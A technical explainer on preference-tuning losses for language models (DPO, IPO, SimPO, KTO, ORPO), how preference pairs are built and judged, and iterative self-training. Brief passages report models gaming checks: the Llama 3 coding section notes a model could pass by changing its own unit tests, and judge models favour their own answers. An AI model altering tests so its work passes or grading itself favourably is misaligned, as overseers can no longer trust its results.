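DPO training has no natural stopping point, because a single label per pair looks like unanimous agreement. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% preference implies a reward difference of 1.1 and a 99% preference one of 4.6, but unanimity implies an infinite difference, which no KL penalty can outweigh. RLHF is partly protected because a reward model trained on many pairs tends to smooth out such extremes. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that removing the reward model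 also removes this protection.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore replaced the reward in the objective with the probability of being preferred, which can't exceed 1. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model and has a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

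IPO sets a target for the difference between the log-ratios instead of rewarding every increase. With β = 0.1 the target is 5. The loss is 25 before training, zero when the difference is 5, and 64 when it is 13, as it is in the displacement example, so training pushes a model that overshoots back towards the target. A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), describes a small artificial experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

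But IPO leaves other problems. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of two answers but not the probability of either. With a target of 5, for example, the loss is zero if the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 10. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO as well as with DPO. The target is also the same for every pair, however wrong the reference model was. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can therefore reach zero loss and still favour the rejected answer. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 10 higher than the chosen answer's, meeting a target of 5 only halves that gap.

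Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, a safeguard that comes with a proof. It divides the preference pairs into separate parts and trains a small LoRA adapter on each with a slightly more cautious form of DPO. To answer a prompt, the combined system weights each answer by roughly the lowest probability that any of the trained models gives it. If three models give an answer probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.01, its weight is about 0.01. An answer therefore seldom appears if only one model gives it a high probability because of a quirk in its part of the data.

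On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chat answers, PEPO's best Llama model beat its starting model in 76.1% of comparisons. DPO with an SFT term won 69.7%, and χ²PO, another method with theoretical guarantees, won 70.7%. PEPO's win rate stayed stable with further training, while DPO's declined. However, PEPO has to run all its component models to generate text, and it doesn't produce a single set of parameters that a group could train further.

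The proof covers only a simplified setting with a finite number of prompts and answers, where the probability of each answer to each prompt can be adjusted separately. In that setting, PEPO needs enough data about good answers to compete with a policy that gives them, whereas DPO's guarantee requires data about every answer. But the number of models the theorem requires grows with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would require more than 8,000 models, while the experiments worked best with two or three. The proof gives a reason for the design, but the evidence that it helps real language models comes from the experiments.

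### Long answers and the judges who like them

Length-normalised DPO counters the loss's bias towards long answers by averaging over tokens. SimPO does the same and also removes the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

SimPO's loss compares the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected answers under the model being trained. The difference is scaled by β, and γ sets how far ahead the chosen answer should be. Suppose the averages are −0.8 for the chosen answer and −1.0 for the rejected one, with β = 2 and γ = 0.5. The chosen answer leads by 0.4 after scaling, which is 0.1 short of the margin, and the loss is 0.74. SimPO compares the model's current probabilities, which determine what it generates, while DPO compares how far those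 probabilities have moved from a reference model's. But SimPO has no term that holds the model near its starting point, so developers have to limit the learning rate and the length of training.

Because the models that judge chat tests share this bias, a fine-tuned model can rank higher on a leaderboard by writing longer answers. AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, offers length-controlled judging to correct for this. Its developers fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with separate terms for the model's quality, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. They then predict the win rate if the answers were equally long. If the quality term were 0.2 and the length term 0.6 on a prompt of average difficulty, the model's win rate would be 69% before the correction and 55% after it.

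SimPO reportedly scored up to 6.4 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for answer length, so length alone is unlikely to explain its success there. But the correction treats length as a pure distraction, so a model loses some credit it deserves when its longer answers are better because they contain more, as is sometimes the case. The correction also doesn't adjust for other features that may sway a judge, such as headings and lists.

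### Losses for unpaired labels and for a single model

Preference pairs are not the most common form of feedback. Users of a chat service usually see one answer and press thumbs up or thumbs down. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) can learn from such labels. It takes its name from two psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the loss as a weight w(y) times one minus a value, and that value depends on the label:

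$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = w(y)\,\big(1 - v(x,y)\big), \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y) - z]\big) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \sigma\big(\beta\,[z - h_\theta(x,y)]\big) & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

The reference point z estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. A good answer reduces the loss only if its log-ratio rises relative to z. With β = 0.1 and z = 4, a good answer with a log-ratio of 10 has a value of σ(0.6), or 0.65, and an unweighted loss of 0.35. The weights let a developer balance a dataset with, for example, ten times as many good labels as bad ones.

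Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in one stage and needs no reference model. Let p(y) be the typical probability of a token in answer y, calculated as e raised to the average log-probability per token. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p(y_w)/(1 - p(y_w))}{p(y_l)/(1 - p(y_l))}\right)$$

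The first part of the loss is ordinary SFT on the chosen answer. The second compares the odds of the two answers, and λ sets its weight. If p is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the second part is −λ log 0.6, or 0.51λ. A group that trains with this loss skips a training stage and doesn't need memory for a second model. The SFT part also works against displacement, because it raises the loss whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely.

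### How much the choice of loss matters

Studies from 2024 questioned whether DPO and its relatives were as good as PPO, the older method. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues found that carefully tuned PPO beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to competitive programming. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues found a smaller advantage for PPO, at most 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general use. Better preference data helped more, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. These results are compatible with the near-tie that Ai2 found for Tülu 3, where the team had made little effort to tune PPO.

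PPO's formula can't be credited with all of this, because even when both methods start from the same model and preference data, PPO also uses a separate reward model and samples fresh answers throughout training. Tang, Guo and colleagues examined the effect of fresh answers in *Understanding the Performance Gap Between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*. At equal KL divergence, online training, which samples new answers as it goes, did better than offline training on a fixed dataset. The gap persisted with different kinds of loss and with larger models, and neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain it alone. Models trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two answers people preferred, but worse at writing good ones. DPO's loss trains models to make that comparison, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers.

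Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared the losses themselves. Li used one code base for about 240 training runs, which cost roughly $705 in total, and trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models on school maths problems from GSM8K. Dutulescu and colleagues made a similar comparison with Olmo 3 7B, training it once with each method on the same 209,000 general preference pairs and testing it on mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge.

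| Method | Li: 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K (%) | Li: 7 billion parameters, GSM8K (%) | Dutulescu and colleagues: average of 11 tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2 | 75.8 | 39.9 |
| Further SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | – |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 41.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 40.7 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 40.6 |

SimPO was the worst method for the small model and the best for the larger one. Much of this difference seems to come from formatting, since Li counted an answer as correct only if it appeared in the expected form. At 3 billion parameters, the untrained model scored 62.9% under lenient marking and 10.7% under strict marking. On the harder MATH problems, the methods scored within 0.54 points of one another at 1.5 billion parameters. An online reinforcement learning method led DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K but by only 0.08 points on MATH.

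Li also compared DPO with 19 variants at the smaller size, using five runs of each. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons, and only SimPO was significantly worse. SimPO's poor result may be due more to its settings than to its loss. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so the chosen answer's average log-probability per token would need to be 5 higher than the rejected answer's to reach the target margin. Even if the model were certain of every token in the chosen answer, the typical token in the rejected one would need a probability below 1%.

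The lack of a clear winner is also only limited evidence that the methods perform equally well. ORPO scored 4.1 points more than DPO and DPO-Positive 3.9 points more, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction, so the experiment could easily have missed gains of one or two points. A software fault had also made 12 of the 20 methods finish with identical losses in all five runs, so those runs were not independent. Li fixed the fault and reran five of the main methods, which kept their order. The two top-scoring variants both help keep the chosen answer's probability from falling. Plain SFT also beat DPO at this size, so their lead may come from imitating correct solutions.

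In the Olmo comparison, which used the settings recommended for each method and covered more subjects, the four preference losses scored within 0.8 points of one another. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise found that none of IPO, KTO, ORPO and a further variant consistently improved on DPO when generating product reviews. Across these studies, the ranking depended on the model's size and the test used, but DPO stayed close to the best offline preference method in most settings.

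Changing the data seems to help more reliably than changing the formula. When Leng and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on sixteen answers per prompt, four group losses averaged between 50.9 and 52.0. DPO on one random pair per prompt averaged 48.5, although pairing the best answer with the worst narrowed the gap. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) kept DPO fixed and varied the dataset, and a small, carefully selected mixture outperformed larger collections. A small team can reasonably start with DPO, add an SFT term if the chosen answers lose probability, and put most of its effort into the preference pairs.

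## What makes a preference pair informative

Since the choice of loss matters little, a small team's main decisions are which answers to put in each pair and how to tell which is better. Early open projects collected the best answers they could get and had a strong model grade them. Later work found that two mediocre answers can sometimes teach a student just as much, provided one is clearly better than the other.

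### Judged pairs and size-labelled pairs

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the dataset behind Zephyr, set the pattern for judged pairs. Its prompts came from six public datasets, and four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 answered each one. The pool ranged from GPT-4 down to Alpaca 7B. It included several sizes of the same model family so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad answers, and a student model would be less likely to mistake style for quality. GPT-4 read the four answers together, scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave its reasons. A reward model trained only on these scores picked the answer people preferred 66.8% of the time, averaged over four datasets of human judgements.

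Ai2 used a larger version of this method for Tülu 3, with about 271,000 prompts, answers from stronger models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and GPT-4o as the judge. It also added answers from its own SFT model so that some pairs were on-policy. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPT-4o's grading at about $10,000.

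A cheaper method, which needs no judge, is to send every prompt to two models of the same family and label the larger model's answer as chosen. Some labels will be wrong, because the smaller model occasionally gives the better answer. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o grade pairs of answers from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time.

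### Learning from two weak answers

The delta learning hypothesis holds that a student model can learn from the difference in quality (the delta) between two answers, even if neither is better than what it would write itself. To test this, Geng and colleagues started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the Tülu 3 model before preference training. They kept the official Tülu 3 prompts but replaced the preference pairs with pairs of answers from small models. The scores are averages over eleven tests.

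| Pairs used for DPO | Chosen model's own average | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Official Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs did 0.4 points better than the official ones. That is too little to call an improvement, but generating the weak pairs took about 6% of the computation and no paid grading.

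These averages hide differences between skills. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, twice the student's 31.2, so in mathematics the student was learning from a stronger model. But Qwen was weaker than the student at instruction following, scoring 64.0 on IFEval against the student's 71.3, and training on its answers still raised the student's score to 78.6. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was almost ten points behind the student on GSM8K, and training on pairs with its answers as the chosen responses raised the student's score from 76.0 to 79.8.

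Geng and colleagues also ran an artificial experiment in which the better answer was the one with more bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct began with an average of 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1. The model had learned to produce more headings, with no limit on how many, and turned nearly every word into one. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, while pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

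### Why a difference can teach

A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to explain these results, although they used it to argue for a different conclusion. Suppose the chosen answers come from a distribution π_w and the rejected ones, independently, from π_l. If training reached the minimum of the DPO loss, the student would become

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

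Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer. The student gives the right answer 60% of the time, a weak model 40% and a weaker one 20%. SFT on the weak model's answers would pull the student down towards 40%. DPO with β = 1, using the weak model's answers as chosen and the weaker model's as rejected, gives the right answer a weight of 0.6 × 0.4/0.2 = 1.2 and the wrong one 0.4 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.3, so the student ends up right 80% of the time. This works even though the weak model is usually wrong, because the formula uses only the ratio between the two models' probabilities. If both models make a mistake equally often, the ratio is 1 and the weight of that mistake doesn't change.

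A small β makes this effect much stronger. At β = 0.1, training to the minimum on the same pairs would multiply the odds of the right answer by about 18,000, so developers stop long before then. The formula amplifies harmless or unwanted differences in the same way. If the larger model also writes longer answers, the student learns to do the same, so Ettinger and colleagues limited the length difference in Olmo 3's chat pairs to 100 tokens.

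Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose accuracy depends only on the angle between its parameters and the ideal ones. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training on the difference between the teachers can improve the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle$$

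Here e₀ is the part of the student's parameters, scaled to length 1, that is perpendicular to the ideal, and e_Δ is the same part of the difference between the two teachers. If the student's cosine with the ideal is 0.8 and the teachers' are 0.4 and 0.2, the student is right about 80% of the time and the teachers 63% and 56%. The left side is 0.072. The right side measures how far the teachers' errors line up with the student's. If the errors are unrelated, its typical size is about 0.2 with ten parameters, which is larger than the left side, but only 0.006 with 10,000.

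Real language models train on similar text and share many errors, so the proof shows that the effect is possible but gives little indication of its size.

### The Olmo 3 pairs

Ai2 adopted delta learning for its Olmo 3 reasoning models partly because a judged dataset needs answers from a varied pool of models, and few open models had visible reasoning traces. Ettinger and colleagues used Qwen3 32B to generate the chosen traces and Qwen3 0.6B to generate the rejected ones. They filtered only the chosen traces, since mistakes in the rejected ones might provide a useful contrast.

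They also tried training the 7-billion-parameter student on the Qwen3 32B traces with ordinary SFT. The average covers ten tests, including the three shown.

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (coding) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model before this step | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the Qwen3 32B traces | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO, Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

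More training to imitate a model's traces lowered the score on all ten tests. Using traces from that same model as the chosen answers in DPO raised the average score by 2.6 points, although instruction following got worse.

This differs from the Tülu 3 experiment because Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2, was much stronger than the student. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that its traces were nevertheless worse than those the student had already trained on. Another possible reason is a mismatch in style, which can make a strong model a poor teacher. Either way, the traces were no longer useful as examples to copy but could still indicate how the student should change.

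For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a long reasoning trace, the team first updated the judged method, using GPT-4.1 as the judge and newer models to write the answers. Models trained on the resulting pairs averaged 55.4 over nine tests, no better than the 55.5 from the pairs made for the previous generation, OLMo 2. Nearly all the newer models were good, so the chosen and rejected answers had probably become too similar. Including answers from weak models in every set raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4.

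Size-labelled pairs alone gave an average score of 57.6, and combining them with the improved judged pairs raised it to 60.4. About two-thirds of that gain came from a single test of mixed reasoning tasks, BIG-Bench Hard, so the higher average is weaker evidence for combining the methods than it first appears.

### Does the chosen answer matter more than the gap?

Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen answer matters much more than that of the rejected answer. They had a reward model rank five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained on different pairs of those answers. When the rejected answer was always the worst, improving the chosen answer from second-worst to best raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. The score rose only from 33.6 to 36.5 when the chosen answer was always the best and the rejected answer was changed from second-best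 to worst.

Improving the chosen answer also widens the gap between it and the rejected answer, so the team ran further comparisons to separate the two effects. Better chosen answers with a similar gap raised the score by 7.1 and 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers fixed added only 0.8 and 1.4 points.

The starting model can't explain the disagreement with Geng and colleagues, because both teams started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. A more likely explanation is that they varied quality over different ranges. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Scores rose as the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers widened to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers also mattered until it roughly matched that of the student model's own answers. Many UltraFeedback answers came from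 2023 models weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so Pan and colleagues may have varied the chosen answers where their quality still mattered and the gap where it no longer did. The teams measured quality on different scales, so the published numbers aren't enough to test this explanation.

Using AlpacaEval also exaggerates the contrast. In the two comparisons with a similar gap, higher-quality chosen answers raised scores much less on IFEval (1.9 and 3.1 points) and GSM8K (2.8 and 0.7 points) than on AlpacaEval.

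The Tülu 3 and heading experiments conflict with Pan and colleagues' argument that a student can't reasonably be expected to write much better answers than the chosen ones. Their formula supports the argument when β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, because the student then converges to the distribution of the chosen answers. They also show that DPO behaves much like SFT when the student keeps writing fresh rejected answers during training. In their test, DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT on the same chosen answers scored 35.8. But when the rejected answers come from a weaker model than the chosen answers do, under the formula the student can surpass both models, as it did in the Tülu 3 and heading experiments.

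Good chosen answers don't guarantee that DPO will improve the student. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, taking chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 72B and rejected answers from the 32B or 14B version made the student worse than it was before DPO, and both answers became less probable during training. The rejected answers were probably much better than anything the student could write, so DPO was suppressing good behaviour.

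In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on rejected answers from a fixed 3-billion-parameter model and chosen answers from progressively stronger models. All the training problems were mathematical, but the student's maths scores barely changed, while its science and coding scores rose steadily. Because the quality of the chosen answers and their gap from the rejected ones increased together, this design can't show which was responsible.

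Lee and colleagues also tested whether the chosen answer has to be correct, using pairs built from 3,500 maths problems in all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Every combination raised the student's maths average, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. They take this as a sign that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. Some of the gain may also have come from further training on maths text, regardless of which answer was labelled as chosen. The labels did matter in a different experiment by Geng and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.4 points when trained to prefer its own answers to a smaller model's, and lost 0.7 when the team reversed the labels.

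### Close pairs and the source of rejected answers

Many pairs in judged datasets offer almost no difference to learn from. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that the two scores differ by less than one point in about half of UltraFeedback's pairs. They trained Llama 3 8B on sets of 5,000 pairs with large, medium or small score margins, and the results worsened as the margin shrank. Training on similar answers also increases the risk of likelihood displacement.

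Developers often discard pairs with a small margin between the two answers. Pang and colleagues instead ran DPO on the clearer pairs, then SFT on the chosen answers from the 7,387 pairs with a margin below 0.5. On three chat tests, this model did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs. A small margin may mean that both answers are good, in which case the chosen one is still worth imitating. However, model judges scored all three tests, so the results are evidence about chat quality more than reasoning.

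Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, found that a smaller model's mistakes worked better as rejected answers than the student's own, even though the student's own mistakes are the ones it needs to stop making. They trained Qwen2.5 students with 7 to 72 billion parameters on programs by GPT-4o, then ran DPO with GPT-4o's correct programs as the chosen answers and programs that failed a test as the rejected ones. In all 18 pairings of a student with a smaller model, the student did better when trained on the smaller model's failures than on its own. For the 14-billion-parameter student, replacing its own failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised the share of solved problems from 59.7% to 63.3%. Generating failures with the smaller models also took between 0.9% and 50.1% of the computation needed to generate them with the student.

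A plausible reason is that the student's own failures are near misses, so DPO penalises many correct steps to which the student already assigns high probability. Cai and colleagues tested this by sampling several failures from one source and selecting among them by their probability under the student. Using low-probability failures gave a score of 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for high-probability ones, although both sets passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths.

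The rejected answer still has to resemble an attempt at the task. Using random text as the rejected answer helped the three larger students no more than further SFT did. Failed programs written for other prompts and programs with shuffled tokens both did better than random text at every size, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on the particular error.

Combining pairs from several model families is harder. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), training Qwen3-8B on each family's dataset in turn left it worse than before, and training on all of them together improved it less than the best single dataset did. Sun and colleagues instead trained a separate LoRA adapter on pairs from each of three families and merged the adapters. The merged adapter raised the model's average score on knowledge and reasoning tests by 6.8 points, 2.1 more than the best single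 adapter.

### When pairs from several models weaken safety

A large difference between two answers can also give the student a shortcut. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using pairs from several sources. The source hardly affected scores on general tests, where the averages for Llama 3.1 8B all lay between 56% and 58%, but it greatly affected responses to safety prompts. The models were safest when they had written both answers themselves and a reward model had picked the best and worst. They complied with harmful requests most often when the chosen answer came from a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, and the rejected one was their own.

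When GPT-4o's answers were used as the chosen responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. Even a linear classifier could distinguish GPT-4o's answers from the student's, so the student could lower the loss by adopting GPT-4o's style without learning which requests to refuse.

Self-written pairs can still make a model less safe. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, most of these pairs contained two refusals, and refusal rates fell after training. The pairs probably need to contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one in a similar style. Pairs from other models don't always reduce safety much when used in a full training recipe. For example, the preference stage changed Olmo 3 Instruct's safety score by +0.4 points at 7 billion parameters and −3.2 at 32 billion.

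### Biased judges

Judged pairs also carry the judge's biases into the training data. Besides favouring long answers, a judge model may favour its own. This matters for datasets such as UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 graded answers that included its own.

This self-preference is hard to measure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies confused bias with quality, since a strong judge that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that eight of 20 judges favoured their own, nine marked their own down, and three showed almost no bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of the strongest biases towards its own answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own.

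The results also depend on the task. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used medical questions and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and favoured answers from other models in its family about as much. Hiding the models' names did almost nothing to reduce this bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task that removed differences in writing style, and self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose work they were grading. Labelling a response as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false. These results suggest that judges respond to both familiar writing and labels, so developers should remove the labels but can't rely on that alone.

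*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that LLM judges favoured their own answers even when grading against a list of specific requirements, particularly answers they recognised as their own.

A judge's bias may have little effect on a trained student when the two answers differ clearly. When Geng and colleagues replaced the labels based on model size with GPT-4o's choices on their best pairs, the student's average score fell only from 63.4 to 62.9. Bias probably matters more for close pairs, where a slight preference can reverse the label. For such pairs, a team can reduce the risk by using a judge from a model family that wrote none of the answers.

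## Repeated rounds: training a model on its own answers

A dataset of other models' answers contains mistakes that the model being trained would never make and lacks some that it makes often. On-policy data contain the model's actual mistakes because they are sampled from the model itself during training. Answers from any other source are off-policy. Song and Zheng (2026) note in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that even answers from an earlier version of the same model count as off-policy, because the model has since changed. Most on-policy methods therefore work in rounds. The developer samples answers from the current model, decides which are good, trains on the result and samples again.

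A model's own answers contain only what it could already produce. Any gain from a round therefore has to come from the step that separates good answers from bad ones, so the information used in that step matters.

### How errors accumulate

A student model trained on a teacher's solutions must continue from its own text when it solves a problem alone. If it drops a minus sign in the third line, it has to write the fourth line after an error that no training example contained.

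A 2011 analysis of imitation learning, in which a student program learns to copy a teacher's actions, gives a rough idea of how errors accumulate. Suppose a task has L steps, and at each step the student departs from the teacher with probability ε, as long as it is in a situation the teacher would also have reached. In the worst case, the student never recovers from its first departure. The probability of a departure is about εL, and a departure spoils half of the steps on average, so the expected number of bad steps is about εL²/2, which is of order εL². If the student instead practises on its own attempts, and the teacher shows it what to do at each point, it can learn to recover, and the expected number of bad steps is then of order εL.

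With ε = 0.0001 and L = 1,000, εL² is 100 and εL is 0.1. Doubling L raises εL² to 400 and εL to 0.2. For a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, εL² is 10,000, the same as the number of tokens in the trace.

Lambert warns that for language models these bounds are more of an analogy. They treat each step as right or wrong, but many tokens can continue a sentence equally well, and training compares probabilities. Models also correct some of their own mistakes, so the worst case is too pessimistic. The better bound holds only if the teacher knows how to recover from the student's mistakes and the student can learn to do the same. Song and Zheng cite mathematics experiments in which a teacher had to continue text written by the student, and its accuracy fell as that text grew longer.

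### Keeping the answers that pass a check

The Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, is one of the simplest loops. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *STaR*:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, and have it write out its reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set.
2. Compare the answers with the answer key, and keep the reasoning that led to correct ones.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model reason towards it. If it succeeds, store the reasoning without the hint.
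4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and repeat the process with the resulting model.

The answer key is the loop's only source of new information. Zelikman and colleagues tested the loop on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life. GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. With STaR, it scored 68.8% without the hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 with thirty times as many parameters. On school maths problems from GSM8K, STaR raised GPT-J's score from 3.1% to only 10.7%, and the hints made little difference.

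Without hints, the model stops improving once it solves no new questions, because questions it always gets wrong add no training examples. Sampling with more randomness finds more correct answers, but Zelikman and colleagues found that many of them came from bad reasoning, and training on these made the models worse. Even a random guess passes the check on a fifth of five-choice questions. The starting model also needs some ability, and GPT-2 was too weak to begin improving even on arithmetic. *EpiCaR* (2026) adds that rewarding accuracy alone in this way often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

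Rejection sampling generalises the second step. The developer samples many answers to each prompt and keeps those that pass a check or get the highest score from a reward model. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 30 attempts have a 96% chance of including at least one correct solution. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is 3%. The method can therefore train a model to solve regularly what it now solves occasionally, but it rarely produces a correct answer to train on when the model almost never solves the problem. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result of the same kind of check as the reward.

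Meta used rejection sampling at a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of its chat model. The team used only rejection sampling until the fourth version, then added PPO. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated the samples. The smaller models trained on its selected answers, so for them the procedure was distillation.

Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training. In each round, people compared answers from the best recent models. A reward model trained on such comparisons picked the best of several sampled answers for SFT, and DPO then trained the resulting model on the newest preference pairs. Every round therefore used new human judgements, which few community developers could afford.

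*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved a great deal at code when trained on data from a larger model, but that training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own output didn't help and could make it worse. Meta then started running the code, so that the check did not depend on anyone's opinion. The model wrote a solution and unit tests for each problem, a program ran them, and the model revised whatever failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. Only dialogues that passed every check went into the training set, which held roughly a million, and each round's improved model generated data for the next. The check was imperfect because the model could also respond to a failure by changing its own tests.

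For other coding data, Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade answers for correctness and style, and at first kept only those with full marks. This strict filtering lowered benchmark scores because it removed too many of the hard prompts. The team recovered the loss by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they passed.

### Fresh preference pairs in every round

Iterative DPO applies the same idea to preference pairs. The current model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model or judge scores them, and the best and worst form a pair. The model trained with DPO on these pairs then generates the next set of answers and becomes the new reference model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classes this as an on-policy method, although within a round the answers gradually become outdated as the model changes.

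Replacing the reference model has a side effect. The best policy for a reward r multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β) and rescales. If training reached that policy in every round and the reward stayed the same, after T rounds the model would be

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

After T rounds, the result is the same as a single round with β divided by T, so the KL penalty for moving away from the original model gets weaker with each round. If two answers start out equally likely, with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the better one's probability rises to 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. If the reward model scores the worse answer higher, that answer's probability rises just as fast.

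*AIPO* (2024) found that splitting a fixed amount of data into more rounds gave better results than using it all at once, but also made answers grow even longer. Too much of this growth eventually lowered performance.

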